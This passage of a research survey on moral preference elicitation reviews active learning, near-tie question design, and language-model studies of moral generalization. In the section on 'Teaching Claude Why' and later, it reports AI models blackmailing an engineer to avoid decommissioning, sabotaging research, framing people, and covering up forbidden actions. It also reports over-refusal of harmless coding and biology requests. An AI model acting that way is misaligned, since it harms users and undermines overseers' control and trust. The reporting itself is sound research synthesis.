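Both studies select from a finished dataset. In online DPO, the model writes new answers as it trains, and a judge, usually another model, compares them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether active selection improves this process. It used four models of up to 7 billion parameters and three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, being helpful, and following general instructions.

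The active method first chooses the requests for which the model's answers are least predictable. From several answers to each request, it then chooses the pairs whose implicit scores are furthest apart. In these pairs, the model already ranks one answer well above the other. Uncertainty sampling would choose them last, so the study does not test near-ties.

Active selection gave little or no benefit. Oh and colleagues found that random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It won all six comparisons judged by a GPT-5 model, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection.

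The active method's clearest advantage was preventing collapse, where a model's score from the judge rises while its general abilities severely decline. In one run, the average reply from Gemma-2B, a small model, shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate for harmlessness rose above 70%. The win rate may have risen because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. With random selection, Gemma's accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under that judge and 12.4 points under another, but it hardly changed under either judge with active selection.

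This protection was not reliable. On the instruction-following task, Gemma lost more than 9 points with either method under one judge, and active selection led to a similar loss in a Llama model that had been stable with random selection. The average loss exceeded 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. Each average covers only three runs, so a single collapse can account for most of the average loss. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make training steadier in fragile settings, but that this benefit rarely justifies the cost.

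They suggest that random selection does well because models have learned so much from their earlier training that most pairs of their own answers are informative enough. This may be less true of moral surveys, where a person answers a few dozen questions and the value model starts with almost no information about that person. An active method that isn't worth the computation for a chatbot could still be worthwhile if it saved a respondent's time.

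### Near-ties that teach a single trade-off

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study near-ties more directly. They argue that two classical rules for designing experiments are poorly suited to preference learning. D-optimal design chooses questions to reduce overall uncertainty about the weights, and G-optimal design chooses them to reduce the largest uncertainty about any prediction. Both rules depend on how uncertain a predicted difference in score is, but not on whether that uncertainty could change which option wins.

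In an invented example, suppose patient A's lead over B is estimated at 3, give or take 2, and C's lead over D at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The classical rules would tend to select A and B for comparison, because that estimate is less precise. But A is almost certainly ahead, since the plausible values run from 1 to 5, whereas C's lead could be anything from −0.3 to 0.7. Zhao and Jun's simpler method subtracts the size of each estimated lead from its margin of error and selects the pair with the highest result. A and B score 2 − 3 = −1, and C and D score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the method selects C and D.

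The reduction in the number of answers needed can be large if only a few pairs are close. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated comparisons, where all but one have a clear winner and the last has a small difference of ε. The number of answers needed grows roughly as d/ε² for a G-optimal method, because it spreads its questions almost evenly, and as d + 1/ε² for their method. With 15 comparisons and a difference of 0.1, these formulas give 1,500 and 115 answers, leaving out constants and logarithms.

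Zhao and Jun also tested the simpler method on a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each selection method chose pairs for training a linear model, which then predicted people's choices on held-out pairs. The simpler method was consistently more accurate than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved more slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the simpler method. This is fairly good evidence that training on questions near a tie can improve predictions for typical pairs, even though a linear model of such preferences is unlikely to be exactly right. However, the training and test pairs came from the same pool, so the training questions were unusual only in how uncertain their answers were.

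A simulation in the same paper shows that focusing on near-ties can fail even when the model is correct. Zhao and Jun created 60 easy pairs, which differed in many ways, and 40 near-ties, which all involved the same trade-off apart from a small overall lead for one side. Uncertainty sampling selected mostly near-ties. After 20,000 answers, it had settled far fewer pairs with confidence than any other method, because those answers gave so little information about the features that decided the easy pairs. A kidney survey would have the same problem if all its close calls set dependents against waiting time, because the model's estimate of how much years of life gained matter could remain uncertain.

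Zhao and Jun's own method avoids this by also considering how uncertain each estimate is, so a clear case can still be selected until the model can predict it confidently. But the method is designed to predict every pair correctly, and it counts a near-tie as much as a case in which one option is far better. For software that mostly handles clear cases, settling the last few near-ties may not be worth the extra questions.

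## Language-model experiments: what dilemmas teach and reveal about other situations

Zhao and Jun took their training and test pairs from the same pool, but a value model trained on edge cases has to predict ordinary cases, which come from a different pool. Some researchers have trained language models on one kind of moral situation and tested them on another. Others have checked whether a model's answers to dilemmas match its behavior in other situations.

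### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI models sometimes behaved badly in invented crises. In one, a model learned from a company's email that the man about to decommission it was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Its main measure was how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

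The first training dataset used scenarios much like the test, in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The AI behaved properly in every example. The second dataset improved these examples by having the AI also reason about its ethical obligations. In the third, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the AI for advice.

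| Training examples | Size in tokens (short pieces of text) | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI behaves properly | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | About 3 million | 19% |

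Training on the advice dataset worked as well on the test as training on the largest test-like dataset, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to better results on a wider automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios corrected behaviour on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

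This is the strongest evidence that a small number of hard cases can teach something broad. But the last row of the table limits how much of the effect we can credit to the cases themselves. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted an answer to each dilemma, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewrite, training on the same kind of dilemmas lowered misconduct by only three percentage points. Skipping an earlier step that polished the dilemmas made no clear difference.

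The rewrite also makes the datasets harder to compare, because Kutasov and colleagues describe no such step for the test-like scenarios. There, the AI's better answers came from adding instructions to the prompt. Some of the advice dataset's advantage may therefore come from its answers rather than its dilemmas. An experiment that produced answers the same way for both kinds of scenario would separate these effects.

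Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why one action is better than another works better than demonstrating the right action. If they are right, their result may not extend to the usual form of moral preference elicitation, where a respondent picks patient A or patient B and gives no reason. A survey that recorded people's explanations would be closer to the advice dataset. But those explanations would come from many people who disagree, whereas Claude wrote all of the dataset's answers to agree with one document.

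The experiment also did not measure the problem of edge cases directly. Nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the model had to act on a clear standard under pressure, and the test could not show whether it had learned how much weight to give honesty when a truthful answer would hurt someone. The transfer also ran in the opposite direction, from advice dilemmas with moderately high stakes (one concerned a copyright dispute over AI-generated content) to test scenarios that were more extreme and more artificial. Kutasov and colleagues did not examine how the training affected the model's responses to everyday requests for advice.

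They also didn't compare hard advice with easy advice, so we can't tell whether the dilemmas had to be difficult. Another of their results suggests that ordinary material can help too. They trained models on about 12,000 stories in which an AI behaves admirably, many about ordinary but challenging conversations with users. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories were not about blackmail or sabotage.

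### How far alignment training carries over

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a gloomier general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was explaining his team's research priorities, so his remark is better treated as an informed summary than as a measurement. It does draw on more recent experience, including incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

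The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious approach, training on scenarios like the test, had narrow effects, and they had to try many datasets before finding one that did better. Their success shows that broad learning from dilemmas is possible, but Lindsey's remark suggests that developers shouldn't expect it by default.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents worked on one failure at a time, so this is mainly evidence that a fix for deception on one test carries over to deception on another,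 which is a smaller change than going from trolley problems to quarrels about rent.

Work at Google DeepMind supports the idea that the answers matter more than the choice of cases. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. They traced an early Gemini model's tendency to blackmail largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, the tendency disappeared when a different teacher answered them, but not when they were left out. The remaining answers seem to have passed on the tendency, though the researchers could not identify which ones did.

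Engels and Nanda's result is a reason to doubt that deleting edge cases from a language model's training data would always protect the model from them. But the result concerns traits that pass from one model to another through thousands of written answers. A small value model fitted to people's choices has no comparable way to pick up a trait from unrelated questions.

Teaching a model the principles first may improve what it learns from cases. Kutasov and colleagues lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories and documents about the constitution. In another experiment, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, models generalized better from alignment training if they had first studied the document describing their intended behaviour. These methods need a written account of the right values to exist already, but moral preference elicitation is supposed to produce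 that account.

### A value or whatever accompanied it

A model can apply what it learned in training to new situations and still have learned the wrong thing. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learns from these choices should recommend any doctor who explains things well, but it could instead learn to recommend family doctors.

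To test whether language models learn a user's values or the superficial features that accompany them, the researchers showed the models a series of choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. The tools differed in a moral value, such as avoiding harm or correcting past mistakes, and in a superficial feature, such as formal or informal language. In the examples, each value always came with the same feature. The user might prefer a formal tool that avoids harm to an informal one that corrects its mistakes, in 5, 20 or 40 different situations. The researchers then swapped the features, so that the informal tool avoided harm and the formal one corrected its mistakes, and asked the model to predict the user's choice.

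Across about 105,000 predictions, the nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Every model scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalize the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. People could recognise the values. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which value a user preferred, they predicted the corresponding choice in 91% of trials.

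The number of examples made almost no difference, and the logistic rule shows why. Let v be the weight on the value and s the weight on the superficial feature. The examples provide information only about v + s, but the answer to the test question depends on v − s. Suppose the examples imply that v + s = 4. A model with v = 1.6 and s = 2.4 gives each of the user's choices in the examples a probability of 98%, but follows the value on the test question only 31% of the time. A model with v = 3 and s = 1 fits the examples equally well but follows the value 88% of the time. More examples of the same kind would make the estimate of v + s more precise but would not distinguish between these models, so the outcome depends on how much weight each model tended to give the value and the superficial feature before it saw the examples.

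For this reason, the 30% is not an error rate. Nothing in the examples proves that the imaginary user cared about harm and not about formality, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned choice isn't always reasonable. They also describe the perfect overlap between values and surface features as a worst case. Real data usually includes some examples where the two don't match. The models learned from examples in the prompt, without further training, and all nine are now old (the newest was GPT-4.1). Those models tended strongly to follow surface features on the benchmark, but it would be risky to assume the same of current ones.

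A questionnaire of sacrificial dilemmas has the same kind of overlap. In every question, saving more people requires harming someone, so we can't use the answers to distinguish a respondent's concern for saving more people from their willingness to do harm. Kahane's evidence that people who accept sacrifices aren't more generous to distant strangers suggests that the two don't always go together. A question about charity, where helping more people harms nobody, would help to distinguish them.

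Factors can also vary together in ordinary cases, and an unusual case may then help separate them. One choice between a curt family doctor and a specialist who explains everything would reveal more about the patient in the example than ten more choices like the earlier ones. Philosophers defend artificial cases because they isolate factors in this way. A questionnaire needs cases that vary each factor while the others stay fixed, and neither a set of typical cases nor a set of strange ones is sure to include them.

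### What a score on dilemmas predicts

Researchers also use dilemmas to measure the values language models already have. In one widely used test, DailyDilemmas by Chiu, Jiang and Choi, a model chooses between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday problems. One is whether to confront a close friend who often stays at your place and eats your food without asking. Each choice counts for the values supported by the chosen action and against those supported by the rejected one, much as in Chen and colleagues' study of Reddit dilemmas.

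These dilemmas cover ordinary subjects but are unusually difficult. According to a comparison of value tests in *GYROval* (2026), GPT-4 wrote them from a collection of everyday actions, and the developers chose actions on which people showed little agreement, which favours near-ties. GPT-4 also wrote a story about the bad consequences of each action, which puts something at stake on both sides. The developers judged the dilemmas' realism themselves by comparing them with 30 Reddit posts.

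Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, examined whether a model's choices in these dilemmas agree with the values it expresses in longer answers. They tested five families of small models, each before and after alignment training. To score the choices, they treated each dilemma as a match between two teams of values and updated the values' ratings after each choice, using an algorithm designed to rate video-game players. For the longer answers, they asked the model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, starting with those it considered most important. Values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

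The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, though alignment training made them somewhat more consistent. Scores for the same model also varied with the length of its long answers, and the five-argument answers differed most from the other two. Every format used the same dilemmas, so the dilemmas can't explain these differences. A developer who replaced strange dilemmas with ordinary ones but kept the two-option format could still misjudge the answers users will read.

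Measurement error probably explains part of the weak correlation. The order of arguments in an essay is an indirect sign of what the writer would choose, and with 301 values and 1,360 dilemmas, many ratings rest on few cases. Random error alone would lower the correlation even if both methods measured exactly the same preferences. For instance, if two runs of each method correlated at only 0.5, the two methods would also correlate at about 0.5. Nair and Wang found that some models' long answers varied a lot from one attempt to the next, and those models' long answers also tended to correlate least with their short answers. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

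Later work reports a similar gap between what models endorse and what they choose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares ten leading models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their decisions in scenarios, and finds that the questionnaire is not enough to characterise the values the models act on. The models made nearly identical decisions in the scenarios, while people's decisions varied widely, so the scenarios can't predict how the models will differ in use.

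Scenarios are still a substitute for ordinary conversations, and researchers in this field often check one substitute against another. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), for example, judges questionnaires against models' advice on moral dilemmas. Some of its dilemmas came from DailyDilemmas, with unclear ones removed. Others were Reddit posts that GPT-4o rewrote in the same concise format, with a clear set of actions. This rewriting removes much of what makes a case ordinary, such as irrelevant detail and the option of doing something outside that set.

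A direct test would compare models' scores on dilemmas with labelled samples of their real conversations, like those Huang and colleagues used to study Claude. Ideally, it would include many models, to show whether those that favour honesty in dilemmas are also more honest with users than other models.

Irrelevant text can also easily shift language models' answers to closely balanced dilemmas. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short irrelevant passage, such as a description of a bad smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. In 680 ambiguous dilemmas, these passages changed the probability that a model chose a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For all but one model, the shifts were smaller in 687 cases where one action was clearly better.

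The logistic rule predicts roughly this pattern. If a distraction changes the difference in score by 0.5, a probability of 50% becomes 62%, but a probability of 99% falls only to 98.4%. The results of a test made up of near-ties therefore depend heavily on incidental wording. The exception to the pattern was a small Llama model, whose probability of choosing the better action in clear cases fell by about 30 percentage points after an unpleasant passage. Shaw and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 and some much smaller models, so their figures are more useful for comparing near-ties with clear cases than for judging current systems.

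The artificial setting can affect the answers too. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI usually go. Their suspicion resembles the worry that people treat a runaway trolley as a riddle. In a scenario related to the blackmail one, misconduct was considerably more common when the AI had a name other than Claude. The incidents with real computer systems show that misconduct isn't limited to fiction, but they don't show that a model misbehaves about as often in real work as in an invented crisis.

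### Searching for faults

Edge cases are easier to defend as a way of finding faults. Companies such as OpenAI write specifications for how their models should behave, and a long list of principles is likely to contain conflicts that nobody noticed. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to look for these conflicts.

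The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues found in Claude's conversations, and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The models also wrote versions of each request in which the user strongly favoured one value. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored how far each answer favoured or opposed each value. In over 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, most of the models differed substantially.

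Zhang and colleagues compare their method to query by committee, a form of active learning that selects the cases on which several models disagree. They reason that models trained on the same specification should behave alike where it is clear and differ where it is vague or contradictory. They checked this with five OpenAI models. Three language models, one of which was also among the five, judged whether each answer complied with OpenAI's specification. The judges rejected all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

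When five very different answers all violate the specification, the specification itself may be at fault. In some scenarios, the principle of assuming that users have good intentions conflicted with the principle of withholding potentially dangerous information, so both answering and refusing violated a principle. Other scenarios revealed a gap in the specification. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every answer because the specification gave them no basis for preferring the helpful ones.

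Looking for disagreement between models is a poor way to find mistakes they all share. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification calls for presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, but a search for disagreement would have missed it. Active learning has the same problem when a value model is confidently wrong.

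The judges were also unreliable, with any two agreeing on only 68% to 77% of answers. The 9.7% figure depends on taking a majority vote, and would have been 49.4% if one judge's objection had been enough. The comparison between high and low disagreement is therefore more trustworthy than either rate.

Some of the faults that turned up affect ordinary requests. Several models refused to write harmless code because it used "unsafe", a feature of the Rust programming language, and Claude Opus 4 refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology. A search that starts from strange conflicts can therefore improve a system's everyday behaviour, provided someone then works out what the right behaviour is.

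Someone building a value model could use the same approach by fitting several plausible models to the answers collected so far, finding the cases on which the models disagree, and asking people about those cases. If the new answers go into a separate test set, they can expose a missing feature or interaction without pulling the fitted weights towards unusual cases.

A stress test doesn't show how often users will meet a fault. The judges rejected all five answers in 1.1% of a random sample of the generated scenarios, but every scenario was designed to contain a conflict. If 1.5% of real conversations contained a similar conflict, and those conflicts caused trouble equally often, about one conversation in 6,000 would be affected.
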